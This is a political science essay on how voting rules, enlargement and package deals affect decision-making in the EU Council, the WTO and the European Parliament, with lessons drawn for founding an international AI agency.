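| 1 to 7 | 1 to 7 | 3 to 5 |
| 1 to 7, and two newcomers at 4 | 1 to 7 | 3 to 5 |
| 1 to 7, and newcomers at 8 and 9 | 1 to 9 | 3 to 7 |
| 1 to 7, and newcomers at 4 and 15 | 1 to 15 | 3 to 6 |

Adding two members with moderate views changes nothing under unanimity or a qualified majority, because their views fall within the range of the existing members' views. Adding one member with extreme views more than doubles the range of policies that cannot be changed under unanimity, but widens it by only one point under a qualified majority. Enlargement should therefore do the most harm where the EU still requires unanimity and a new member's views are far from all the others'.

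The example concerns which policies can change, while the studies measure how long a change takes. Schulz and König connect the two by assuming that when a pivotal government objects, the others may offer it money or a concession on another law, and that this bargaining takes time. They therefore expect decisions to take longer when the stuck range is wider. The assumption is plausible, but it isn't part of the theory, in which governments with full information would see at once whether a proposal can pass.

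### How much unanimity delays a law

Schulz and König collected 5,183 Commission proposals for binding laws from 1984 to 1994. By December 1995 the Council had decided 3,708 of them, half of those within 156 days of the proposal. But about one in seven took a year or more, and the Council took 3,626 days, almost ten years, to adopt a 1984 proposal on exemptions from value-added tax.

Leaving out the undecided proposals would remove the slowest cases, and treating them as if they had ended in 1995 would make them look faster than they were. Schulz and König therefore used event history analysis, which medical researchers also use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It estimates the hazard rate, which here is the chance that the Council will decide a still-undecided proposal in the next short interval. The analysis still includes each undecided proposal as one that lasted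 at least as long as it was observed.

Schulz and König estimate that a proposal takes 4.8 times as long under unanimity as under a qualified majority, with the policy area, the type of law and the year held constant. Giving the Parliament a formal role nearly quadruples the time. Proposals outside the EU's core business of farming, trade, competition and the internal market also take longer, which they attribute to wider disagreement among governments on those subjects.

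The factor of 4.8 probably overstates the rule's own effect. Governments keep unanimity for the subjects on which they least want to be outvoted, and legislation on those subjects would be slow under any rule. A better test is what happened when the treaties changed the rule for a subject. The Single European Act of 1987 moved many subjects from unanimity to majority voting, and by 1988 more than 80 percent of newly proposed directives, the laws that set goals for states to write into national law, came under it. Jonathan Golub, in *In the Shadow of the Vote* (1999), found that the median time to adopt a directive nevertheless rose somewhat up to 1991 and sharply afterwards.

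Golub still finds that voting rules affected how quickly directives passed. In his model of 1,141 directives proposed from 1974 to 1995, a coefficient b changes the expected waiting time by (e^b − 1) × 100 percent. The coefficient for majority voting in the 1970s is −1.36, so a directive under that rule took 74 percent less time than one under unanimity. The Luxembourg Compromise, an informal understanding of 1966, let a government insist on unanimity when it claimed a vital interest, and historians of the EU had assumed that it paralyzed the Council in this period. Golub instead infers that governments were outvoting each other, or at least expected to be outvoted, well before 1987. The reforms then brought no gain in speed because the same treaties gave the Parliament a larger role. The cooperation procedure of 1987, which added a second reading, lengthened the wait by 147 percent, and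 the codecision procedure of 1993, which gave the Parliament a veto, lengthened it by 174 percent.

### Whether new members slowed the Council

Golub also tested the accession of Greece in 1981 and of Spain and Portugal in 1986. Neither had a statistically significant effect on the speed of legislation, under unanimity or majority voting. The share of possible coalitions large enough to pass a law had fallen from nearly 22 percent before 1973 to under 10 percent after 1986, which alone would suggest a slowdown. Golub suggests that there was none because states with very distant preferences are unlikely to be admitted. A candidate must accept existing EU law and show that it can apply it, and the existing members must agree to admit it. His later article, *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making* (2007), repeated the analysis on 1,669 directives and again found no effect of enlargement,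 but its data end before the largest enlargement, in 2004.

König (2007), in *Divergence or convergence*, estimated governments' positions in each policy area from their parties' election manifestos. He compared the distance between the most extreme governments with the time needed for almost 9,500 proposals made from 1984 to 1999. Laws took longer when these governments were further apart, especially in the EU's core areas. König expected new members with distant positions to slow the EU down, so he recommended lowering the voting threshold. His distances are approximate because manifestos are written for voters at home and many EU laws concern matters on which parties have published no opinion. But they come from a source other than the vote, as Ganghof demands.

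Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too big to run*, find that enlargement slows legislation. They examined every directive, regulation and decision that the Commission proposed from 1976 to 2006, and they attribute the delay to the effort needed to reach agreement in a larger group, which Buchanan and Tullock call the decision cost. Because the data end in 2006, they cover very little of the EU's experience after 2004.

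*The Impact of the Eastern Enlargement on the Decision-Making Capacity* (Toshkov, 2017) provides the longest record of the eastern enlargement. Ten states joined in 2004 and two more in 2007, most of them formerly communist, and many people expected deadlock. Toshkov compared proposals made before and after May 2004 under the procedure that the Council shares with the Parliament, and found that the two groups took about the same time to pass. More than 60 percent of the later directives were adopted within two years, compared with slightly under 50 percent of the earlier ones. The Council, alone or with the Parliament, adopted 276 directives in the five years before mid-2004 and 220 in the five years after, while its regulations rose from 827 to 854 and its decisions from 1,131 to 1,340.

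Toshkov's evidence on preferences explains why so little changed. He used experts' estimates of where each government stood on 115 disputed issues. The twelve newcomers held similar positions on 79 of them, but they rarely faced a united group of old members and had too few votes to block much. In 28 cases they all favoured staying close to the status quo, and in 15 of those the EU moved away from it anyway. In Council votes from 2007 to 2015, the newcomers clearly formed a separate bloc only on environmental policy. The states that often dissented included the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Austria and Denmark, all members before 2004. In the table's terms, most newcomers were either near the middle or outliers that a qualified majority could outvote.

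### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they study different laws. Golub studied only directives, because he considers them more important than regulations and decisions, many of which make routine adjustments to farm prices or customs duties. However, directives make up less than a fifth of EU legislation, and König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, disputes that they are more controversial. Council agendas separate items that ministers approve without discussion from items that they debate. Ministers debated 27 percent of directives and 16 percent of regulations between 1987 and 1993, but 10 percent of directives and 17 percent of regulations between 1995 and 1999. Almost half of all debated items concerned agriculture, which the EU governs mostly by regulation. A study limited to directives therefore misses many of the conflicts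 that enlargement might have made worse.

The choice of statistical model also matters. The widely used Cox model does not assume a shape for the hazard rate, but in its basic form it assumes that a factor such as majority voting multiplies the rate by the same amount at every moment. Schulz and König found that this is false for the EU, so they used a log-logistic model, which allows the rate to rise and then fall. For roughly the first 300 days, a proposal is much more likely to pass under majority voting than under unanimity, and after that the chances are about equal. In a 2007 article, Golub criticized four earlier studies of this kind as unreliable. But König points out that when Golub himself changed from a log-logistic model to a Cox model, the effects of three variables reversed direction.

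The rules for a proposal can also change while it is waiting. A directive proposed in 1985 under unanimity might fall under majority voting from 1987. In 1999 Golub divided his data at each treaty change and treated every unfinished proposal as undecided on that date, and he criticized König and Schulz's early work for ignoring the problem. Hertz and Leuffen let the values of their variables change over time within a single model.

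None of these methods can correct for laws that nobody proposes. The Commission may not propose a law that would fail, so a deadlocked subject can disappear from the data and leave the average speed unchanged. It also withdraws proposals. Golub calculates that without withdrawals and a cut in new proposals, the backlog of directives would have grown by 40 percent from 1986 to 1992, instead of by one seventh. *Business as usual* (2008), a study of legislative output, finds that existing members changed their behavior in anticipation of an accession, which caused short rises and falls in the number of laws but no lasting decline. Comparing the years just before and just after an enlargement can therefore make a change in timing look like a change in capacity.

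Governments have also usually amended the treaties to change the voting rules around the time of an enlargement, partly because they expected trouble. Nugent (2015), in *Enlargements and Their Impact on EU Governance and Decision-Making*, argues that every round after the first helped to make decisions more efficient by prompting such changes. If that is correct, a finding that enlargement did no harm reflects the combined effect of enlargement and the new rules, and would not apply to an organization that grew and kept its old rules.

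The enlargement of 2004 is a partial exception, since it came with stricter voting rules. The Treaty of Nice required a qualified majority of weighted votes, a majority of states and, if a member asked for a check, 62 percent of the population. Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, calculated that the share of possible coalitions able to pass a law fell from 7.8 percent with fifteen members to 3.6 percent with twenty-five. A convention led by the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed a simpler rule that would have raised the share to 22.5 percent, but the governments agreed on a version that gives 10.1 percent. That version, in use since 2014, requires 55 percent of states and 65 percent of the population.

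The Nice rule was in force throughout the post-enlargement years in which Toshkov found no slowdown, so the share of coalitions able to pass a law fell by more than half with little visible effect. Tsebelis had warned that this share does not account for preferences. Like-minded states may form the same coalition repeatedly, even if it is one of very few that could pass a law.

The negotiations over the new rule also show how hard it is to take voting power back. The Treaty of Nice had given Spain and Poland 27 votes each, only two fewer than Germany, which had twice the population of either. Any rule based on population would have removed this advantage, and changing the treaty required unanimity. Spain and Poland blocked the convention's text in December 2003. The other members won their consent the following year by raising the thresholds for passing a law, which made laws easier to block.

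### Foreign policy and Hungary's veto

All these studies concern ordinary legislation. The EU still decides mostly by unanimity on foreign policy, sanctions and its long-term budget. The effect of the voting rule is clearest when a state opposes the majority both on ordinary legislation and on matters that require unanimity, as Hungary did under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán.

In September 2015 the Council voted to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers among the member states, over the objections of Hungary and three other eastern members. Hungary could not block the decision, but it took in nobody under the scheme, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that Hungary had broken its obligations. Majority voting produced a quick decision but poor compliance, which is the danger in Maggi and Morelli's model, even in an organization with a court.

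After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Hungary repeatedly used its veto over EU decisions that require unanimity. In May 2022 it held up a ban on Russian oil until the other states exempted pipeline oil. In December it blocked an 18 billion euro loan to Ukraine, which needed unanimity because it required changing the EU's long-term budget. It gave way in a package deal that also reduced the EU money that other governments were withholding from Hungary over corruption and the rule of law. A year later Prime Minister Viktor Orbán left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine, but he blocked a further 50 billion euros in aid. He accepted that aid in February 2024, when the other 26 governments were preparing to provide the money without him.

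These episodes fit Munger's description of the veto as property better than Tsebelis's assumption that veto players do not trade their consent. They also resemble Voeten's account of the superpower that can act alone. Hungary's veto was most valuable when the other members needed its consent, as they did for sanctions on Russia, which expire unless every member agrees to renew them. It was less valuable when the other 26 could act outside the EU's procedures with moderate difficulty.

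A change of government changes the distance between veto players but not their number. Hungary held a parliamentary election in April 2026, and any new government would have the same veto as Orbán's but could have a very different ideal point. In the last row of the table, if the government at 15 moved to 7, the stuck range under unanimity would shrink from 1–15 to 1–7, while under a qualified majority it would stay at 3–6. After such a move, texts that Hungary alone had blocked should pass quickly. If some remained stuck, that would suggest that other governments had shared Hungary's objections and let it take the blame.

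Golub's data contain an earlier case, the election of Margaret Thatcher in Britain in 1979. She demanded a reduction in her country's payments to the EU and threatened to obstruct other business until she got it. After 1979 the waiting time for directives rose by 38 percent under unanimity and by 362 percent under majority voting. The increases fit the theory, but their relative size does not, since one extreme government should cause more delay under unanimity. The estimates may reflect a general breakdown of cooperation over money, or other changes at the same time. König objects that Golub's variable only marks a date and does not measure what the British government wanted.

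### Admitting members in sequence

If members' preferences matter more than their number, the order in which states join an organization can matter too. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), argue that an organization ends up with rules that demand more of its members if it starts with the states that want the most cooperation and admits the others later.

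Suppose five states have ideal points at 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8 on a scale of strictness, where having no rule counts as 0. No rule is in force, and adopting or changing one requires unanimity. If all five negotiate together, the state at 2 accepts nothing stricter than 4. If the states at 6, 7 and 8 begin alone, they can adopt a rule at 7. The state at 4 then joins, because a rule at 7 is three points from its ideal and no rule is four points away. It would prefer a looser rule, but the founders can block any change. The result is four members and a rule at 7, instead of five members and a rule of at most 4.

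The problem comes later, when the rule needs correcting. Suppose technical change reduces the rule's effect from 7 to 5. The three founders alone would have agreed to tighten it again, but the state at 4 now vetoes any increase. The founders can avoid this by adopting a qualified majority before they admit anyone, for example one that lets three votes out of four restore the rule. The state at 4 still has reason to join, because even a rule at 8, the strictest that any founder wants, would leave it no worse off than staying outside.

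The EU has followed a similar sequence, and candidates accepted decades of existing law because membership gave them access to a large market. The state at 2 in the example has no such reason to join. A rule at 7 is five points from its ideal, while having no rule is only two points away. It would join only if exclusion left it more than three points worse off, for instance through lost trade. This is the main weakness of starting an AI agency with a small membership. If the United States or China were the state at 2, a strict agreement among the others would give it less reason to join than a lax one, unless the founders controlled something it needed.

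## The World Trade Organization: consensus among a growing membership, and package deals

The EU usually changed its voting rules around the time it admitted new members. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets common rules for trade between countries, has grown much more without changing its rule. It began in 1947 as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty among 23 states, became the WTO in 1995, and now has about 166 members. It decides by consensus, so a proposal fails if any member present formally objects. The number of formal veto players has therefore risen about sevenfold. The WTO's founding agreement allows a vote when consensus fails, but members do not adopt new rules that way. They have instead relied on package deals to get past these vetoes, with one large success and one large failure.

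### Nine rounds of negotiation

Members have rewritten the rules mainly in long negotiations called rounds. The table's dates and participants come from Moser and Rose (2012), *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, and its subjects come from Wolfe (2010), *Endogenous Learning and Consensual Understanding in Multilateral Negotiations*. The tariff cuts are estimates by Will Martin and Patrick Messerlin, which Moser and Rose reproduce in a column on their research. The estimates for the first five rounds cover only the United States, and the rest are averages for industrial countries.

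| Round | Years | Participants | Months | Average tariff cut | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 | 26% | Tariffs |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 | 3% | Tariffs |
| Torquay | 1950–51 | 38 | 7 | 4% | Tariffs |
| Geneva II | 1955–56 | 26 | 16 | 3% | Tariffs |
| Dillon | 1960–62 | 26 | 22 | 4% | Tariffs |
| Kennedy | 1964–67 | 62 | 37 | 37% | Tariffs, anti-dumping |
| Tokyo | 1973–79 | 102 | 74 | 33% | Tariffs, other trade barriers |
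| Uruguay | 1986–94 | 123 | 91 | 38% | The above, plus services, intellectual property, agriculture, textiles, dispute settlement |
| Doha | 2001– | 153 | Unfinished | None | Most of the above, plus environment, development, customs procedures |

The early rounds do not fit Moser and Rose's claim that rounds grew longer "consistently with the number of participants". Three rounds with 23 to 26 participants took 6, 16 and 22 months, while the Torquay round, with 38, took only 7. From the Kennedy Round onwards, length did rise with the number of participants, but the number of subjects rose too.

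The later rounds also achieved more. Martin and Messerlin estimate that members cut tariffs by 39 percent per year of talks in 1947, by 2 to 6 percent in the next four rounds, by about 11 percent in the Kennedy Round, and by about 5 percent in both the Tokyo and Uruguay Rounds. These last two rounds had several times as many participants as the rounds of the 1950s, yet they cut tariffs at about the same pace while also negotiating many other issues.

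### Whether numbers caused the slowdown

Nine rounds are too few to separate these influences, so Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months on average to negotiate. They used a Cox model, which is also used in the studies of EU legislation. Their estimates imply that doubling the number of parties lowers the rate at which talks conclude by about 36 percent, and that having parties from more than one region halves it.

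This effect is large, but it is too small to explain the length of the GATT's Uruguay Round. If it applied to world trade talks and the rate of conclusion stayed constant over time, the increase from 23 parties to 123 would have made that round about three times as long as the 1947 round, or roughly 18 months, but it took 91. The sample also contains only talks that ended in agreement, so it cannot show whether larger groups fail more often. Most of Moser and Rose's checks confirm the effect, but it loses statistical significance in the one that controls simultaneously for the presence of the EU, the United States and existing trade blocs among the parties.

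A rival explanation is that the subjects became harder. A tariff is a number, so two governments that want different tariffs can settle on one in between. From the Tokyo Round onwards, members also negotiated over regulations, subsidies and product standards, which Wolfe, citing the political scientist Gilbert Winham, describes as hard to define, often concealed and impossible to compare. Wolfe argues that governments cannot bargain over a problem until they share an understanding of it, and that this understanding comes from the talks themselves. In the 1980s, for example, it was not obvious that a crisis among grain farmers called for cuts in both export subsidies and domestic support. The members of an AI agency would probably need similar time to understand the problems they negotiate over, however few vetoes there were.

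Wolfe also suggests that new commitments are hard to reach because states take their existing ones seriously. Since 1995 a state that breaks WTO rules has risked losing a formal dispute, so commitments are more binding than they were under the GATT. The WTO's appeals body stopped working around 2020, after the United States blocked new appointments. If enforcement had been the main obstacle, agreement should have become easier after that, but there is little sign that it did.

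Another explanation is the rise of China and India as necessary parties, meaning states without which the others see no point in signing. India was one of the GATT's 23 founders and has had a formal veto from the start. But for decades the rich countries negotiated mainly with each other and extended the resulting tariff cuts to everyone else. The Kennedy Round cut tariffs by more than a third even though developing countries made up 44 of the 74 members by its end. Once exporters in rich countries wanted access to the Indian and Chinese markets, a deal that left those markets unchanged was no longer worth much to them.

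The talks of July 2008, which came close to settling the main terms of the Doha Round, support this explanation. Seven participants (Australia, Brazil, China, the EU, India, Japan and the United States) did the decisive bargaining, without most of the WTO's 153 members. The talks broke down over how easily developing countries could raise farm tariffs when imports surged, with India and China on one side and the United States on the other. The number of members still matters, because the seven would have had to win over everyone else, but the talks failed before that stage.

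### How a package deal gets past two vetoes

Suppose two states, A and B, must agree on how strictly to regulate trade in services and how strictly to limit subsidies, each on a scale from 0 to 4. A wants no rules on either, so its ideal point is (0,0). B wants the strictest rules on both, so its ideal point is (4,4). The status quo is (1,3), a weak rule on services and a fairly strict one on subsidies.

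The two states cannot agree to change either rule alone, because any change would move it away from A's ideal of 0 or B's ideal of 4. But they can agree on a package at (2,2), which tightens the rule on services and relaxes the one on subsidies. Both gain, because each state's ideal is √(2² + 2²), or 2.83, from the package and √(1² + 3²), or 3.16, from the status quo.

The package works because each state gives ground where policy is already near its ideal and gains where policy is far from it. In squared distance, A loses 3 on services and gains 5 on subsidies. If every point of distance mattered equally, A would be 1 + 3 = 4 points away before the deal and 2 + 2 = 4 after it, so it would gain nothing. The states would then have to care most about different issues for a deal to be possible. If A minds subsidies twice as much as services and B minds services twice as much as subsidies, each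 goes from 7 weighted points away to 6.

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, argue that by linking issues in this kind of exchange, states can complete more agreements that leave everyone better off. At the time, most of the linkages that attracted attention looked like attempts by a country to use its power or its veto on one subject to win concessions on others.

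The agenda setter still has an advantage. If A writes the package, it can propose about (1.76, 1.76), the point nearest its ideal that B would accept. If B writes it, the result is about (2.24, 2.24). Any of these packages also uses up the available gains, because it lies on the line between the two ideal points, where no change can help both states. A successful package can therefore make the next round harder, unless the states' preferences change or they find new issues to trade.

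A third veto can end the deal. The table gives the distances for A, B and two possible third states.

| State's ideal point | Distance from the status quo (1,3) | Distance from the package (2,2) |
|---|---|---|
| A at (0,0) | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| B at (4,4) | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| Third state at (0,4) | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Third state at (4,0) | 4.24 | 2.83 |

A third state at (0,4) wants no rule on services and strict limits on subsidies. The status quo already suits it, so it vetoes the package. It would also veto any other package on these two issues that A and B might accept, because the status quo lies inside the three states' unanimity core, the triangle formed by their ideal points. A third state at (4,0) would accept any package that A and B both want, so its veto would not block agreement.

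States can sometimes revive the deal by adding an issue. Suppose the state at (0,4) also wants a development fund of size 4, while A and B want none and none exists. If the package adds a fund of size 1, the third state's distance falls from 4.24 to 4.12, and A's and B's fall from 3.16 to 3.00, so all three accept. But if the third state insists on a fund of size 2, A's and B's distances rise to 3.46, and they reject the whole package, including the parts they liked. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, makes the general point that adding issues or parties can create room for agreement but can also reduce or destroy it. Larger packages are also harder to negotiate, and Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that both of these early studies emphasize this difficulty.

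### The Uruguay and Doha Rounds

In the Tokyo Round, the agreements on trade barriers other than tariffs bound only the states that signed them. The Uruguay Round was instead a single undertaking, in which nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, and every member had to accept the whole result. Rich countries wanted rules on services and intellectual property, and developing countries wanted better access for their textiles and farm goods. Trezise (1991), in *The Uruguay Round*, reported that after four years the talks had passed their December 1990 deadline with nothing settled. After the GATT's director-general, Arthur Dunkel, put forward a complete draft, members signed a final agreement in April 1994 that created the WTO and covered all of these subjects.

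Mutual gain was only part of the reason countries accepted the package. The United States and the EU also left the old GATT for the new WTO, which ended their GATT obligations to any state that stayed behind. A country that disliked the package therefore could not keep the status quo by refusing it, and risked losing its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. In the example, the state at (0,4) vetoes (2,2) if refusing leaves the rules at (1,3), but signs if refusing would put it more than 2.83 points from its ideal.

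The Doha Round, which began in 2001, kept the single undertaking but had no comparable threat behind it, because a member that refused a Doha package kept all its rights under the Uruguay agreements. Large economies could also negotiate regional and bilateral agreements instead, so they had little to lose if the round failed. The economist Robert Baldwin wrote in 2004 that a complex set of such agreements was increasingly likely to replace the multilateral system.

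Some of the round's subjects also made agreement harder. At Cancún in 2003, ministers failed to agree partly because many developing countries opposed new rules on investment, competition policy and government procurement. Members dropped those three subjects in 2004, which kept the round going for a while. According to Wolfe, the 2005 conference in Hong Kong could not agree on the formulas for cutting tariffs and subsidies, members suspended the talks in 2006, and the ministers who met in 2009 hardly discussed the round. Agriculture was still unresolved in December 2025, when the EU agreed with the WTO's director-general that no broad outcome on the subject was in prospect, according to EEAS's *EU Statement at the Trade Negotiations Committee* (2025).

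The single undertaking lets states trade one issue for another, but it also means that disagreement on the hardest issue can delay all the others. Nearly every member stood to gain from simpler customs procedures, but under the Doha rules they had to wait for a deal on farm subsidies.

### Two narrower agreements

Members eventually took customs procedures out of the Doha package and adopted the Trade Facilitation Agreement at Bali in 2013. About 160 states accepted it by consensus, which is strong evidence that a large membership does not by itself prevent agreement. Developing countries could choose their own timetables for most of the obligations, which helped. In July 2014 India withheld its consent to the next legal step, then gave it that November after receiving better assurances about its public food stocks. Here again a member traded its veto for concessions, as Munger describes.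 The agreement came into force in 2017.

The fisheries negotiations took longer. In 2022 members adopted an agreement that bans subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing depleted stocks, and it came into force in September 2025. They could not agree on subsidies that help fleets grow too large, so they left these for later talks. Under Article 12, the agreement ends if members do not adopt comprehensive rules within four years of its entry into force, unless they decide otherwise.

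The expiry clause gives members that value the existing ban a reason to avoid delay. In FCDO's *UK Statement for Trade Negotiations Committee* (2026), the British ambassador called fisheries the most likely area for progress and said that the risk of losing the agreement added urgency. He also said that the share of fish stocks that are overfished has risen from 18 percent when the talks began 25 years ago to nearly 40 percent now. But a member that would rather keep its subsidies has less reason to fear expiry, so the clause may put pressure on the wrong states.

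### The Yaoundé conference of 2026

The WTO's ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026 and ended the meeting without an overall declaration, as the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reports. The chair's summary, reprinted in *MC14 Reactions* (2026), lists three decisions: one on small economies, one on how product and food standards apply to developing countries, and one to continue the fisheries talks. Members had already approved the first two in Geneva.

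The main dispute was over a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions such as downloads and streaming. Members had agreed to it temporarily in 1998 and renewed it at every ministerial conference since. According to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026), the United States wanted a long or permanent extension, Brazil would accept only about two years, and India moved from opposing any extension towards a compromise. The ban lapsed at the end of March.

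The large membership and the difficulty of the subject explain little here, because the last disagreement was mainly between two states, over the length of the extension. The standard theory also wrongly predicts that the United States would accept a two-year extension, since that was closer to its position than the default, expiry. In Ganghof's terms, the United States had a sacrifice ratio below one. It may have hoped for a better offer later, or it may not have needed the WTO's ban very much. *MC14 Reactions* summarizes an article in which the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, wrote that his government would seek results regionally, bilaterally and, if necessary, alone.

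A package deal also broke down. At earlier conferences, members had negotiated the ban together with a second temporary measure, which barred certain complaints under the WTO's intellectual property agreement. These complaints target policies that break no rule but reduce a benefit another member expected. The United States wanted to allow them, while India and several other developing countries did not. Renewing both measures had given each side something it wanted and something it disliked, but in Yaoundé both lapsed. The ban was still lapsed in October, when a two-day meeting of the WTO's General Council ended without decisions (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

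Procedure may have contributed. In September, Cameroon told members that at each of the last four conferences most ministers had left after about two days, before decisions were taken, according to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026). The delegates who stay can still object, but they may lack the authority to make concessions.

### Agreements among willing members

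Some members have tried to avoid the vetoes by making plurilateral agreements, which bind only the states that join. In Yaoundé, 66 members that account for about 70 percent of world trade announced interim arrangements to bring their Agreement on Electronic Commerce into effect. They want to add it to the WTO's rules, but that still requires consensus.

In July the group, by then 67 members, had to defend its interim arrangements in the General Council, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Pakistan objected that the group was using WTO staff and the director-general, who had agreed to be the official keeper of the ratifications, without the consent of all WTO members, though it said it had no problem with the agreement's contents. India asked what the institutional basis for the arrangements was and warned about the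 precedent. The United States said the pact was not a WTO agreement. The director-general replied that WTO rules did not prevent her from accepting the role.

Members can have a reason to block a rule that does not apply to them. If willing members can always go ahead without the others, a member with a veto has less to trade for concessions on agriculture or food stocks. The dispute is then also about how the WTO makes decisions, and Pakistan and the group are much further apart on that than on electronic commerce.

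Members' votes and statements also don't reliably show what they want. About two thirds of the African, Caribbean and Pacific group's members have joined a plurilateral agreement on making foreign investment easier, which WTO members have also not added to the organization's rules. Yet the group as a whole has nothing positive to say about plurilateral agreements, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026).

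Members could settle the matter by changing the rule, but that also needs consensus. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) finds that four years of reform talks have not narrowed the main differences, although members broadly agree on keeping consensus. The founders of an AI agency could avoid this problem by stating in its charter that some members may adopt stricter rules among themselves and use the agency's staff to apply them. If the charter omits this provision, any member that benefits from blocking such agreements can later block an amendment to allow them.

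## The European Parliament: how the right to propose gives power over governments

WTO members mostly bargain over texts that their own delegations write, whereas governments in the European Union vote on proposals that the Commission writes and the European Parliament tries to amend. From 1987 the EU made many of its laws under the cooperation procedure, in which the Parliament could not stop a law that every government wanted. Tsebelis (1994), in *The Power of the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter*, argued that the Parliament nevertheless had an important power that scholars had overlooked. If the Commission backed a parliamentary amendment, the governments could accept it by a qualified majority but could change it only by unanimity. Tsebelis called the Parliament a conditional agenda setter because it could choose the text that governments voted on only under certain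 conditions, including the Commission's support.

### Easier to accept than to change

The procedure began with a Commission proposal and an opinion from the Parliament. The Council then adopted its own version. The Parliament had three months to accept, reject or amend that version, and the Commission decided which amendments to include in a revised text. The Council could pass the revised text by a qualified majority, alter it by unanimity or let it lapse.

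Suppose again that seven governments have ideal points from 1 to 7, this time on a scale of strictness, and that a law needs five votes to pass. The status quo is 0, the Commission's ideal point is 8 and the Parliament's is 9. The government at 3 accepts any law below 6, because 6 is as far from its ideal point as the status quo is. The governments at 4 to 7 accept even stricter laws, so a proposal at 5.9 gets five votes.

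The governments at 1 and 2 would rather have no law, and those at 3, 4 and 5 would prefer a milder one. But the Council can change the proposal only if all seven governments agree, and the government at 7 wants a stricter law. No change suits both it and the government at 1, so the Council must accept the proposal at 5.9 or pass no law. The government at 3 accepts a law 2.9 points from its ideal because having no law is 3 points away.

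If five votes were also enough to amend the proposal, the governments at 1 to 5 would bring it down to 5 or lower. Those at 3 to 7 would raise anything below 3, so the result would lie between 3 and 5. The table shows the strictest law the Parliament could obtain under each rule, for different positions of the status quo.

| Status quo | Five votes adopt, unanimity amends | Five votes adopt and amend | Unanimity adopts |
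|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | No change |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | No change |
| 3 | No change | No change | No change |

The Parliament gains most when the status quo is far from what most governments want. At a status quo of 1 or 2, the unanimity rule for amendments doesn't help it, because no five governments would agree to change its best proposal anyway.

The Parliament's power also depends on disagreement among the governments. If all seven had an ideal point of 4, they would unanimously amend any proposal to 4. A new member with extreme views makes a unanimous amendment less likely. An enlargement that would cause deadlock if adoption required unanimity can therefore strengthen the Parliament if a qualified majority is enough to adopt a proposal.

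The Parliament must also be able to agree on an amendment. At the second reading it needed a majority of all its members, not only those present. Members divided their time between Strasbourg, Brussels and their constituencies. Tsebelis reports that the Parliament's leaders concentrated floor votes on Wednesdays and made reducing absenteeism a top priority.

Writing the first draft may give little power if others can amend it. Tsebelis's example is the health care plan that Hillary Clinton presented for her husband's administration. Congressional committees considered so many contradictory changes that the plan collapsed. The president, however, can only sign or veto a finished bill from Congress. Tsebelis therefore regards Congress as the agenda setter in American legislation, despite the attention presidential initiatives receive.

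### Moser's criticism and the evidence from amendments

Moser (1996) objected that Tsebelis had either analyzed the procedure incompletely or specified its rules inaccurately. Moser modeled the rules as the treaty stated them and the institutions applied them, and got considerably different results. In this model, the Parliament had no influence before the second reading, though amendments could succeed in some cases.

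The example shows why the Commission's role is a problem for Tsebelis's argument. An amendment needs the support of the Commission, which also wrote the original proposal. If the Commission's ideal point is 8, it will propose 5.9 without prompting. If its ideal point is 4, it will propose 4 and refuse to go further. The Parliament has no effect in either case.

Tsebelis (1996), in *More on the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter*, replied that this kind of result depends on the restrictive assumptions that policy has one dimension and that everyone has complete information. Suppose the Commission at 8 believes that the government at 3 has an ideal point of 2.5. It will propose 4.9 to be safe. If members of the Parliament know that government better, they can propose 5.9, and the Commission will gladly accept. The Parliament may also raise matters that the Commission did not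 consider when writing its proposal.

Tsebelis also argued that Moser had misunderstood a treaty article that dates from the Treaty of Rome. Under this article, the Council needs unanimity to amend a Commission proposal at any stage, so an amendment that the Commission adopts at the first reading is as well protected as one it adopts later. Tsebelis pointed to thousands of parliamentary amendments, most of which succeeded in the first round, where the Parliament has no role in Moser's model.

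These successes are good evidence against Moser's prediction but weaker evidence of how much power the Parliament had. Some amendments may have corrected drafting errors or added points every government would have accepted anyway. The number of amendments can also understate the Parliament's influence, because the Commission may include in its first draft what it expects the Parliament to demand.

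The size of the effect also depends on the institutions' policy positions. König and Poeter (2001) note that some scholars place the institutions on a single scale from less to more integration, while others think their positions vary from issue to issue. If positions vary, the Commission is the Parliament's ally on only some laws, so an average across all laws is a poor guide to any one of them.

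### A veto compared with the right to propose

The Maastricht Treaty introduced the codecision procedure, which gave the Parliament a veto over many laws. The conventional view was that this made the Parliament more powerful, but revisionists thought its power to propose under the cooperation procedure had given it more influence. Rasmussen (2000) describes a wider debate over whether each reform that took effect between 1987 and 1999 had increased the Parliament's power.

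The example supports the revisionists, at least for the original version of codecision. If talks with the Parliament failed, the Council could return to its own text, which became law unless a majority of all the Parliament's members rejected it. A Parliament at 9 prefers almost any law to the status quo at 0, so the Council can offer a law at 4 and expect it to accept. Under the cooperation procedure, the same Parliament got a law at 5.9. A veto does little for a Parliament that wants more change than the governments do, though it would be useful to one that wanted less.

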